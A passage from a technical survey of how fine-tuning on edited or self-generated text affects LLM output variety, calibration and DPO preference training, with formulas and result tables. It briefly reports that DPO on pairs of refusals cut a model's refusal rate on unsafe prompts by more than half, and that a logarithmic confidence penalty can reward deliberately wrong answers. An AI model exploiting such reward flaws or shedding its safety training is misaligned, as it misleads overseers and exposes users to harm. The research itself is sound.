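where $y^\star(x)$ is the most likely completion. If that completion has a probability of 0.1 on half the prompts and 0.0001 on the rest, the coefficient is 5,005, nearly all of it due to the harder half. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples completions and reads off their probabilities can avoid this dependence if it draws the same number for every prompt. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid it, under further assumptions about the model.

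This requirement is hard to meet for long texts. Even if the most likely 200-token answer averaged only 0.1 nats per token, the model would produce it about once in 500 million attempts. The paper therefore also addresses completions that are close to the most likely, which need far less coverage.

The reinforcement learning version shows what self-rating does to the shares. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ on KL divergence from the original model, the best solution is

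$$p_\beta(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$ this squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. The formula doesn't take truth into account, so sharpening helps only where the model's most likely answers are also its best. If the canal model credits British engineers 50% of the time, names Lesseps 30% of the time and leaves out the builder the other 20%, sharpening raises the false answer to 66% and lowers the true one to 24%.

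In the paper's experiments, which used models from 2024 and earlier, choosing the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, across seven models and six tasks. SFT on those choices also improved performance. One of the proofs suggests when to stop sharpening, because greedy decoding is certain to find the most probable completion once its probability exceeds one half. Concentrating the distribution further on that prompt gains nothing for a developer who decodes greedily and reduces variety for one who samples.

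### One good attempt or one success in many

Variety matters most when a program can check many attempts and keep any that works. Researchers measure success in this setting with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $s$ on each independent attempt, pass@k is $1 - (1 - s)^k$.

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@100 falls from 93% to 50%. The original model has the higher average pass rate when each problem gets seven or more attempts.

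*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, reported this pattern across several model families and reinforcement learning methods, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained on checkable rewards did better than their starting models at small $k$ but worse at large $k$. The starting models could already sample the reasoning that the trained models used. On this account, reinforcement learning redistributes probability among solutions the model already had, while training on another model's solutions can add new ones. The results from the small edits described earlier fit the idea that another model's solutions can add new ones, since training on those edits more than doubled the share of hard mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in 16 attempts.

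An exact filter for correctness would raise $s$ to 1 wherever it was above zero, so the losses at large $k$ must come from approximating that filter. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, there is an 82% chance that ten samples will include no correct answer. When that happens, the problem drops out of the training data, and updates on easier problems change how the model approaches it, with no examples from the problem itself to counteract them.

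This is still disputed, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states the opposite conclusion in its title, for reinforcement learning with a curriculum. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a new ability. If training raises a success rate from one in 100,000 to one in ten, the solution was already in the original distribution, but a few hundred samples would almost certainly have missed it.

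The outputs a model can reach also depend on the prompt. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 write five solutions, one after another, to each programming problem. Each prompt after the first included the earlier attempts and asked for a different solution. They then removed the earlier attempts from the prompts and ran SFT on all five solutions without checking any of them. A control used five solutions that the model had written independently.

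The table gives the change from the untrained model in percentage points.

| Benchmark | pass@100, independent solutions | pass@100, varied solutions | pass@1, varied solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | +0.7 | +10.8 | −2.2 |
| MBPP+ | +1.8 | +12.5 | −1.7 |
| DS-1000 | −3.4 | +12.4 | −6.4 |

Independent samples made little difference, roughly as the cancellation predicts. Varied samples include each new idea once, however rarely the model would normally produce it. In the canal example, the route, the occupation and the debts would each make up a third of the targets if three answers never repeated an idea. This also explains the drop in pass@1, since the weaker ideas get as much of the data as the best one. The trained model still did better than the original once each had two or three attempts.

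The gains held on problems left out of training. The working programs also differed more in structure, not only in variable names. Across the three benchmarks, the original model failed 600 problems on all 200 attempts, and the trained model solved 244 of them. Luck explains some of that, but the original model solved only 37 problems that the trained model missed. No outside solutions entered the data, so Qwen could evidently produce much of what it needed when the prompt included its earlier attempts. A base model's pass@k under one standard prompt therefore understates what it can solve, which weakens any claim about a fixed boundary.

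### Variety after supervised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on other people's text narrows outputs too. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained six models on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example answers. They measured how much the words and phrases in different responses to the same prompt overlap, from 0 to 100, where lower means more varied. Five of the models date from 2023 or 2024, and Qwen3-8B from 2025. The "TOFU" columns give results for an alternative loss the researchers designed.

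| Model | Stories: before | SFT | TOFU | Short instructions: before | SFT | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 44.5 | 21.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 45.0 | 21.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 11.2 | 12.2 | 44.5 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 12.7 | 31.5 | 44.9 | 24.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 12.4 | 17.6 | 46.6 | 21.8 |

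Ordinary SFT increased the overlap in every case except Qwen3-8B's stories, which became slightly more varied. The researchers attributed this to the model's earlier training, because it kept trying to reason step by step before writing.

Quality also rose, from 3.5 to 4.7 out of 5 for Llama's stories as scored by another model, and some of the lost variety was probably incoherence, so these figures alone don't prove over-sharpening. The TOFU results are stronger evidence, because the overlap was roughly half that found after SFT while quality stayed within about 0.3 points. Most of the extra repetition was therefore not needed to get better answers.

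Klypa and Cherednichenko blame two things, neglect of rare patterns in the training data and forgetting of what the model knew before. TOFU, short for Tempered Focal loss, addresses both. It computes the push on each token from a sharpened copy of the model's distribution. If the model gives the target 0.7 and one alternative 0.3, squaring and rescaling turns 0.7 into 0.84, and the push on the target falls from 0.30 to 0.16. Training therefore eases off before the real probabilities become extreme. The loss also multiplies the push by a weight that depends on the target's original probability $p$:

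$$g(p) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma\, p\, (1-p)^{\gamma-1} \log p$$

With $\gamma = 2$, a target token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.03, and one with probability 0.1 gets 1.22. This is the opposite of the token reweighting that would have weakened the canal correction. The word "after", with probability 0.02, would keep a weight of 1.11. Nobody has yet tried this loss on edited targets.

In mathematics, TOFU raised the share of problems that models solved at least once, compared with ordinary SFT. On the MinervaMath benchmark, it raised this share from 30.9% to 38.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the model's average success rate fell from 15.1% to 14.7%. The trade-off was much worse on GSM8K, where the same model gained 6 points in problems solved at least once but lost 13 in average success.

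### Six generations of a model's own text

Training each model on its predecessor's output repeats the sampling losses in each generation, and researchers call the result model collapse. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, ran six such generations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model. In each generation, the model wrote 80 documents on 40 topics, and Mitchell fine-tuned it on 40 of those documents. One line of models trained on a random selection, and two others trained on filtered selections.

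One filter kept the documents in which the model's next-token distributions had the highest average entropy. The other ignored the model and looked for repetition in the text, using an estimate of the information in each word:

$$\hat{H} = \frac{n \log_2 n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Lambda_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of words and $\Lambda_i$ is the length of the shortest run of words starting at position $i$ that hasn't occurred earlier in the document. Repeated phrases increase $\Lambda_i$ and lower the estimate.

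| At generation 6 | Random selection | Filter on model entropy | Filter on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information per word (bits) | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.43 |
| Distinct three-word phrases | baseline | +7% | +42% |
| Vocabulary | baseline | +4% | +30% |
| Repeated four-word phrases | baseline | −3% | −19% |

The differences of 3% to 7% were within the noise. According to Mitchell, the entropy filter had a weak result because the model's entropy depended mostly on how familiar the topic was, so the filter selected unfamiliar topics rather than varied writing. The two filters often selected different documents.

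Filtering on repetition slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Part of the filter's advantage comes from the choice of measures, because all four give better scores to less repetitive text, which is what the filter selected for. The measures don't show whether the documents stayed accurate. Mitchell ran each condition once, with few documents. The significance tests compare the documents from one line of models with those from another, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the whole experiment were repeated.

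Keeping older data is another defence. Mitchell cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), who found that error stays bounded if developers add synthetic text to the earlier data rather than replace that data with it. For a pipeline of edits, this means keeping the original human-written examples and the edits from previous rounds alongside the new edits.

### Training a model to spread its answers

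SFT doesn't have to narrow anything. It fits the distribution of the targets, so varied targets should produce varied outputs. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested this on 12 models with between 0.6 and 27 billion parameters. ("Calibration" in their title means matching a requested distribution, which is separate from whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.)

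The training prompts asked for one random number from a named distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and spread. One method used ordinary SFT on numbers drawn from that distribution, with a new draw each time a prompt was repeated. The other trained the model on the correct probabilities for each next digit. Both methods reduced error on types of distribution that were not in the training data, typically by a factor of two to four.

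The effect carried over to words. Asked for a random day of the week, Qwen3-14B originally said Wednesday 80% of the time. After either kind of training, its most common answer made up roughly 40% of responses, while an even spread would give each day 14%. Asked for a random city, Gemma 3 27B originally named one of four cities in 74% of its answers. That share fell to 15% after training with full probabilities as targets and 24% after training with sampled numbers.

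Across 102 requests of this kind, the share of distinct answers in 100 samples rose for 8 of the 12 models. For Qwen3-14B, it rose from 11% to 49% with full probabilities and to 36% with sampled numbers. But it fell from 36% to under 20% with both methods for Llama 3.2 3B, which started with more variety than most. GPT-OSS-20B gave more distinct answers on a benchmark of open-ended requests, but its score for useful variety dropped from 3.8 to 2.2 with full probabilities and to 2.6 with sampled numbers.

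Arithmetic performance declined most consistently. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on bare numbers, with the reasoning switched off, may have taught the models to answer too briefly. If so, the damage comes from the format of the training examples rather than the spread itself, and an editor could avoid it by supplying several full-length answers to each prompt. For the canal question, the editor would keep the answers about the occupation and the debts, each with its own wording of who led the work.

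## How edits damage calibration

A loss of variety can also harm calibration, because a model that gives the same answer every time looks certain whether or not it is right. Edits can harm calibration even when outputs stay varied, because they change what a model writes about its own certainty.

### Answer probability and stated confidence

Answer probability is the probability that a model gives a particular answer, in any wording. If the canal model names Lesseps in 30 of 100 samples, its answer probability for Lesseps is about 0.3. Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own certainty, such as "I'm 90% sure" or "probably". SFT trains it like any other text, and it doesn't have to match the answer probability. The canal model could add "without doubt" to all 100 samples, even though only 30 of them name Lesseps.

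Researchers often measure calibration by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence and comparing confidence with accuracy in each. The result is the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

Bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ answers, with average accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_b$. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared gap between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and its correctness $a_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

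$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_i)^2$$

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right and gives a confidence of 0.6 each time. Its calibration error is zero, and its Brier score is $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$. After training on edited answers, it still gets 60% right, so an accuracy benchmark would show no change, but its confidence is now 0.9. The calibration error rises to 0.3, and the Brier score worsens to $0.6 \times 0.1^2 + 0.4 \times 0.9^2 = 0.33$.

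Both versions of this model also lack discrimination, the ability to assign higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for both versions. Lowering every confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 would restore calibration, but a user still couldn't tell which answers to check.

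Editing and filtering can make a model overconfident in three ways. An editor may insert a fact the model hasn't learned, which trains it to assert things it hasn't learned. A filter may keep lucky guesses and discard unlucky ones. An editor may also delete hedges, checks and changes of mind because they look like clutter.

### What the editor knows and the model doesn't

*Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) attributes miscalibration to human demonstrators, who may know more than the model. An editor who has just read an encyclopaedia can reasonably write that Lesseps "certainly" led the work. The model gets only the question, but SFT trains it to write "certainly" too.

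*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows that imitation can also make a model treat its own guesses as evidence. In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of these choices, without the prize's location, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. Both patterns hold in the records, but when the model picks a box itself, it predicts a prize with certainty, although its chance of finding one is only one half.

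Let $\theta$ be the location of the prize and $a$ the choice of box. The model updates on its own choice as if the expert had made it:

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta), \qquad \text{whereas} \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks a choice that the model made without knowing $\theta$, so the choice gives no evidence about where the prize is. The model was well calibrated when it assigned each box a probability of one half. Its error is in what it predicts about its choice afterwards. Similarly, a model could name Lesseps at a sensible rate and still write "certainly" after whichever name it sampled.

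The false evidence can outweigh real evidence. In another example, a player chooses repeatedly among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 by chance and loses. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3, rather than any given other machine, is the best to a third of what they were. But the expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best, so the model treats its own play as evidence and doubles the odds instead. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of three simulated games of 20 rounds. When the researchers stopped it from counting its own choices as evidence, it was playing mostly the best machine by the end of all three.

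More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the records are already accurate. Ortega and colleagues contrast this problem with the compounding errors that DAgger addresses, which would disappear if the learner matched the expert exactly. Their remedy, like DAgger, has the expert label the situations that the learner reaches. The problem becomes negligible when the context reveals what the expert knew. For example, a confident correction is safe if the user's prompt includes the encyclopaedia article.

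### Training on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) provide the main early evidence in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts under varied prompts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the harm appeared as it learned them.

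A model trained only on facts it didn't know answered 37.5% of test questions correctly when training was stopped early, and 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. Between those points, its accuracy on facts it had reliably produced before training fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Training on facts the model originally got right under some prompts but not others gave the highest test accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. These figures measure accuracy, but a model that answers every question equally assertively also becomes more overconfident as it gets more of them wrong.

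Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that can't learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions can still lower its loss by learning what those answers look like in general. They trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the target for unfamiliar examples was always B or C, half the time each. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards 50% B and 50% C. When the targets were spread evenly over four letters, its predictions moved towards 25% each, which is the correct probability for each answer when the model doesn't know. On open questions, the model gives the same kind of guess as a specific name, and the reader can't see how uncertain it is.

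Later work confirms the effect but revises the explanation. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies that found the effect in short answers, long-form text and individual claims within instruction data. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes much of the damage to interference between similar facts. After learning that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same thing about "Loc_fcfb42" caused no such mistakes, even when the model learned many new facts of this kind. If the model had picked up a habit of asserting things it didn't know, both kinds of name should have caused errors.

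Both explanations may be right, because interference damages facts the model already knew, while Kang and colleagues mainly explain how the model responds to questions it could never answer. In the newer paper, penalising drift in the model's outputs reduced the interference, as did freezing some of its parameters when it didn't need to learn new facts.

### Guesses that happen to be right

Suppose a model guesses on 400 four-option questions whose answers it has not learned. About 100 guesses are right, and a filter for correctness keeps only those, removing about 300 wrong guesses that were just as firm. Training on the remaining 100 raises both accuracy and confidence on those questions, so testing on them would not reveal a calibration problem. The training does not teach the model the answers to new questions, but it may make the model more confident in its guesses on them.

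*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that overconfidence grew from round to round under three common methods of self-improvement, and that recalibrating the model afterwards removed much of it. Self-training can increase overconfidence even without a filter. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, trained it on all its answers, and repeated the cycle five times. They tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions. The original model got 57.3% right but gave its answers an average probability of 0.963, so they first calibrated it by dividing its logits by a temperature of about 10.5, then measured the drift from that baseline.

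Accuracy and AUROC hardly changed, but confidence ended 4.9 points too high. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0% among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence. The researchers traced the sharpening to training on each sampled answer twice and to truncating the tail of unlikely tokens. With one pass over untruncated samples, the entropy of the model's outputs stayed flat, as expected from the cancellation derived earlier. But confidence ended 7.3 points too low, so steady entropy doesn't guarantee calibration.

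Keeping only the more confident half of the answers made confidence 4.6 points too high, while keeping a random half left it almost unchanged. This supports the general worry about selection, but the filtered result comes from a single run. The experiment also doesn't directly test the case of lucky guesses, because the filter selected for confidence rather than correctness.

Most of the change was a uniform shift in confidence, which a new temperature after each round could undo. The researchers could choose that temperature without correct answers, by restoring the calibrated model's average entropy. For nearly every variant of the loop, this gave a calibration error within 0.01 of the error from fitting the temperature to correct answers.

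### Deleting doubts and checks

An editor who shortens a model's reasoning will usually find that most of its doubts were unnecessary. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where reasoning models questioned a step without having hit an obvious error. On average, only 24% of these doubts arose in reasoning that was wrong. But doubts were still useful. When the researchers cut off failed attempts by two other models and inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", about 15% of the attempts reached the right answer. Without a phrase, attempts that were continued from a late point almost never recovered.

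A second paper, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), measured what happens when training removes the doubts. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 mathematics problems, with and without a full solution in the prompt. Without the solution, the model wrote about 13,000 tokens per problem, including 183 doubt words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". With it, the model wrote about 1,900 tokens per problem, including nine such words. The rate of doubt words fell from 14 per thousand tokens to five.

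They then trained the model on 800 correct responses of one kind or the other. The table shows percentage accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Responses written unaided | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Responses written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

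The same model wrote every response in both sets, and all of them were correct. But the sets also differed greatly in length, so the table can't isolate the effect of doubt. To test that effect more directly, the researchers used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and penalized ten doubt words. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, but by less than when the model learned from a copy of itself that could see the solution. Some of that larger fall may come from losing expressions of doubt that the ten words don't cover.

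Doubt is more useful on some tasks than others. In chemistry, training a model to imitate a copy of itself that saw helpful context shortened its answers and raised accuracy. The chemistry training set has only six main question types, and its test questions are of the same types. The mathematics set has about 14,000 different problems, and its tests use unfamiliar ones. An editor can probably delete checks safely when a task is repetitive, but the model may need them for a problem unlike those in its training data.

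While these experiments measured accuracy, *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) looked at stated confidence under the same kind of training. After Qwen3-8B learned from a copy of itself with access to hidden information, its average confidence on science questions rose from 0.90 to 0.97. Its accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 59 points to 48. The gap narrowed in all eight combinations of model, task and method, so these figures don't support the paper's claim that such training makes overconfidence worse.

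The clearest damage was to discrimination. On tool-use tasks, Qwen3-8B's average confidence reached 0.996, and a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in only 8.5% of pairs, down from 39.6%. The other model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, improved on the same measure, from 35.1% to 50.3%.

### Relabelling unknown facts as "I don't know"

An editor can sometimes improve calibration by replacing an answer with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues did this for the half of a training set containing facts the model didn't know. When trained on the original answers with early stopping, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. When trained with "I don't know" as the target for unknown facts, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36%, while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. Longer training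 reduced accuracy with the original answers. With the edited ones, it didn't reduce accuracy on the questions the model answered, though the model answered slightly fewer.

The "I don't know" label has to go on questions that are unfamiliar to the model. Kang and colleagues compared a model trained to give this answer on unfamiliar questions with one trained with the same number of these labels placed at random. The first abstained more as questions became less familiar, while the second abstained about equally often regardless of familiarity. A developer must also test familiarity on the model that will be trained. If a different model wrote the samples, it may have different gaps in knowledge.

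Reinforcement learning can teach abstention too, if the rewards favor it. One of Kang and colleagues' reward schemes gave +2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. For a model that is right with probability $p$, the expected score from answering is $2p - 3(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ exceeds 0.6. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was always at least as good, and the model guessed.

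### Matching words to measured accuracy

A hedge keeps more information than a refusal. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) samples several answers to each question, estimates confidence from how often they contradict one another, and edits a matching hedge into the target. Either a second model works the hedge into the sentence, or a fixed phrase is added after the sentence. This matches stated confidence to the probability that the model gives the answer, but doesn't check whether the answer is true. A model that wrongly credited British engineers with a canal nine times out of ten would learn to make that claim with high confidence.

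Zhang and colleagues instead replace the model's stated confidence with its measured accuracy. They sample the model's answers to a question without showing it the hidden information, then calculate the share that are correct. If three in ten canal answers correctly name Lesseps, the edited target ends with "Confidence: 0.3". They make the same replacement in the prompt of the copy that sees the hidden information, then train as before. Eight samples per question were enough, while fewer left the model overconfident.

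With this edit, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on the tool-use tasks fell from 99.6% to 69.9%, close to its accuracy of 70.6%. But its calibration error was still 0.228, because it was overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, and these errors cancelled in the average. A right answer now had higher confidence than a wrong one in 55.5% of pairs, up from 8.5%. On science questions, the edit made the model underconfident by 12 points.

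### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and used reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, and it then equals $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model has no reason to prefer an answer that is less likely to be right.

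Subtracting a logarithmic penalty instead would also make $q = p$ the best choice, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it can reward deliberate mistakes. At $p = 0.5$, the best expected reward would be $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. A model could earn 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier version and also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

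Zhang and colleagues compared this reward with their edited confidence on Qwen3-8B. In the table, "self-distillation" means training on the token probabilities of a copy of the model that has hidden information.

| Training | Science: accuracy | ECE | Brier | Tool use: accuracy | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 74.5% | 0.169 | 0.184 | 65.7% | 0.304 | 0.315 |
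| Reward with Brier penalty | 65.8% | 0.143 | 0.152 | 61.9% | 0.175 | 0.218 |
| Self-distillation | 80.6% | 0.157 | 0.177 | 66.2% | 0.298 | 0.303 |
| Self-distillation with edited confidence | 80.3% | 0.141 | 0.134 | 70.9% | 0.133 | 0.164 |

The Brier penalty improved calibration but lowered accuracy by nearly nine points in science and four in tool use. The formula gives the model no incentive to sacrifice accuracy for calibration, so the loss probably comes from the difficulty of optimising both together. The penalty was also a rival to the researchers' own method, and another team might have tuned it better. Still, editing only the confidence statement is a simple way to change it without changing the reasoning the model learns.

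Any edit that makes an overconfident model less confident can improve its calibration score. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers, calibration error measured without rescaling fell by 0.072. Relative to its calibrated starting point, however, the model ended 19 points underconfident, and its AUROC did not improve significantly. A developer who reports only the calibration error could mistake the drop for better judgement.

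Confidence labels also go out of date. If training teaches the canal model who led the work, "Confidence: 0.3" becomes too low. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by drawing new samples during training. A developer with a fixed set of edits would have to measure accuracy again after the model has learned the correction, then update the label.

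## Training on the original and the edit as a pair

When a developer runs SFT on a corrected answer, the original isn't used, even though it contains the mistake the model should stop making. The developer can instead train on both texts as a preference pair, with the edit marked as better. The two canal answers share 190 of their 200 tokens, so this pair isolates the mistake far more precisely than two separate samples would. However, the usual loss for such pairs can make the edit less likely along with the original.

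### What the DPO loss compares

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on pairs without a separate reward model. With $y^+$ for the edit and $y^-$ for the original, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big), \qquad r(y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The constant $\beta$, often 0.1, scales the change in log-probability. The implicit reward $r(y)$ is positive if training has made $y$ more likely. Both rewards start at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69, and the loss falls as the gap between them grows.

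Let $c$ be the text before the first difference, and let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the rest of each answer. Then

$$\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x) = \log p_\theta(s^+ \mid x, c) - \log p_\theta(s^- \mid x, c)$$

because $\log p_\theta(c \mid x)$ appears in both terms and cancels. It cancels for the frozen copy too, so the 90 tokens before the faulty clause contribute nothing to the loss or its gradient. SFT on corrected answers would reinforce the engineering opening that tends to lead to errors, but DPO doesn't.

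At the first token that differs, training on the pair also avoids pushing down the alternatives. SFT on corrected answers alone pushed down the openings of other good clauses along with "British". In DPO, the terms for the other tokens cancel, which leaves +1 on "after", −1 on "British" and zero on every other token, all multiplied by $\beta\,\sigma(r(y^-) - r(y^+))$.

Later tokens have different contexts in the two answers, so they don't cancel even where the wording is the same. Deshmukh and colleagues found that shared tokens after an edit accounted for only 5% to 6% of the difference in log-probability between corrections and originals, but a suffix that no longer fits the edited text can still do harm. In the canal pair, DPO raises the probability of "Those four years of digging" after the clause about a decade and lowers it after the clause about four years, where it fits. A developer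 can avoid this by cutting both answers off after the clause or by limiting the loss to the changed tokens, as Deshmukh and colleagues do.

### How the preferred text becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on how much training widens the gap between the edit's log-probability and the original's, so it can fall even when both probabilities fall. Suppose the edit's log-probability goes from −12 to −15 nats and the original's from −10 to −30. The gap rises from −2 to +15. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rewards are −0.3 for the edit and −2 for the original, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.17. But the model is only a twentieth as likely to write the edit as it was before training.

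This wouldn't happen if training could adjust each token's logit separately, because raising "after" and lowering "British" can only make "after" more likely. It happens because tokens share parameters. A model computes a token's logit by multiplying a vector for the context with a vector for the token, entry by entry, and adding up the results. Suppose the token vectors are (2, 0) for "Yes", (−2, 0) for "No" and (−3, 1) for "Never", and a developer trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". A training step moves the context vector along the difference between their vectors, which is (1, −1). That changes the logit of "Yes" by +2, "No" by −2 and "Never" by −4. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. (Training also changes the token vectors, which partly counteracts this.)

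Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, observed this in real models by training several on a single prompt with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Such falls are not always harmful. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

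Training on pairs of similar answers can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of a set of unsafe prompts and marked refusals as better than compliance. The model already refused often, so for more than 70% of prompts both answers were refusals, and another model chose the better one. After DPO on these pairs, the share of training prompts the model refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. An editor who makes a refusal politer also creates a pair of two refusals.

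Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, had already linked falling probabilities to pairs that differ in few tokens, as Razin and colleagues report. That would be bad news for small corrections. But when Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of pairs sorted by edit distance, the distance didn't predict the fall. A measure based on the model's internal vectors did:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

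$S^+$ is the sum of the context vectors at every position of the preferred answer, and $S^-$ is the same sum for the rejected one. The ranking by this score exactly matched the ranking by severity of the fall. Scores tended to be higher when the rejected answer was longer, which is a reason to be wary of edits that greatly shorten a text. The test used pairs of separately written answers, and even the closest of those probably differed by more than a clause, so it doesn't show that small edits avoid the fall.

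Pal and colleagues, among others, proposed adding an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the preferred text. In the refusal experiment, such a term prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate further.

### Revisions as contrasts

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that small revisions make good pairs because the two answers differ in fewer irrelevant ways. They had GPT-4 Turbo revise Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 prompts, improving clarity, correctness and engagement while keeping most of the text. For comparison, they made pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better answer from scratch, and others in which it chose the better of two Llama samples.

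They also designed a loss, APO-zero, that specifies which way each probability should move:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{APO\text{-}zero}} = -\sigma\big(r(y^+)\big) + \sigma\big(r(y^-)\big)$$

The first term falls only if the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was before training. A second version, APO-down, lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the rejected answer's more. It suits a model that already writes better answers than the preferred ones in the data, which could happen if a weak editor rewrote a strong model's output.

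The table gives the largest gain in percentage points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. SFT used only the preferred answers.

| Preferred answer | DPO, June | DPO, August | SFT, June | SFT, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
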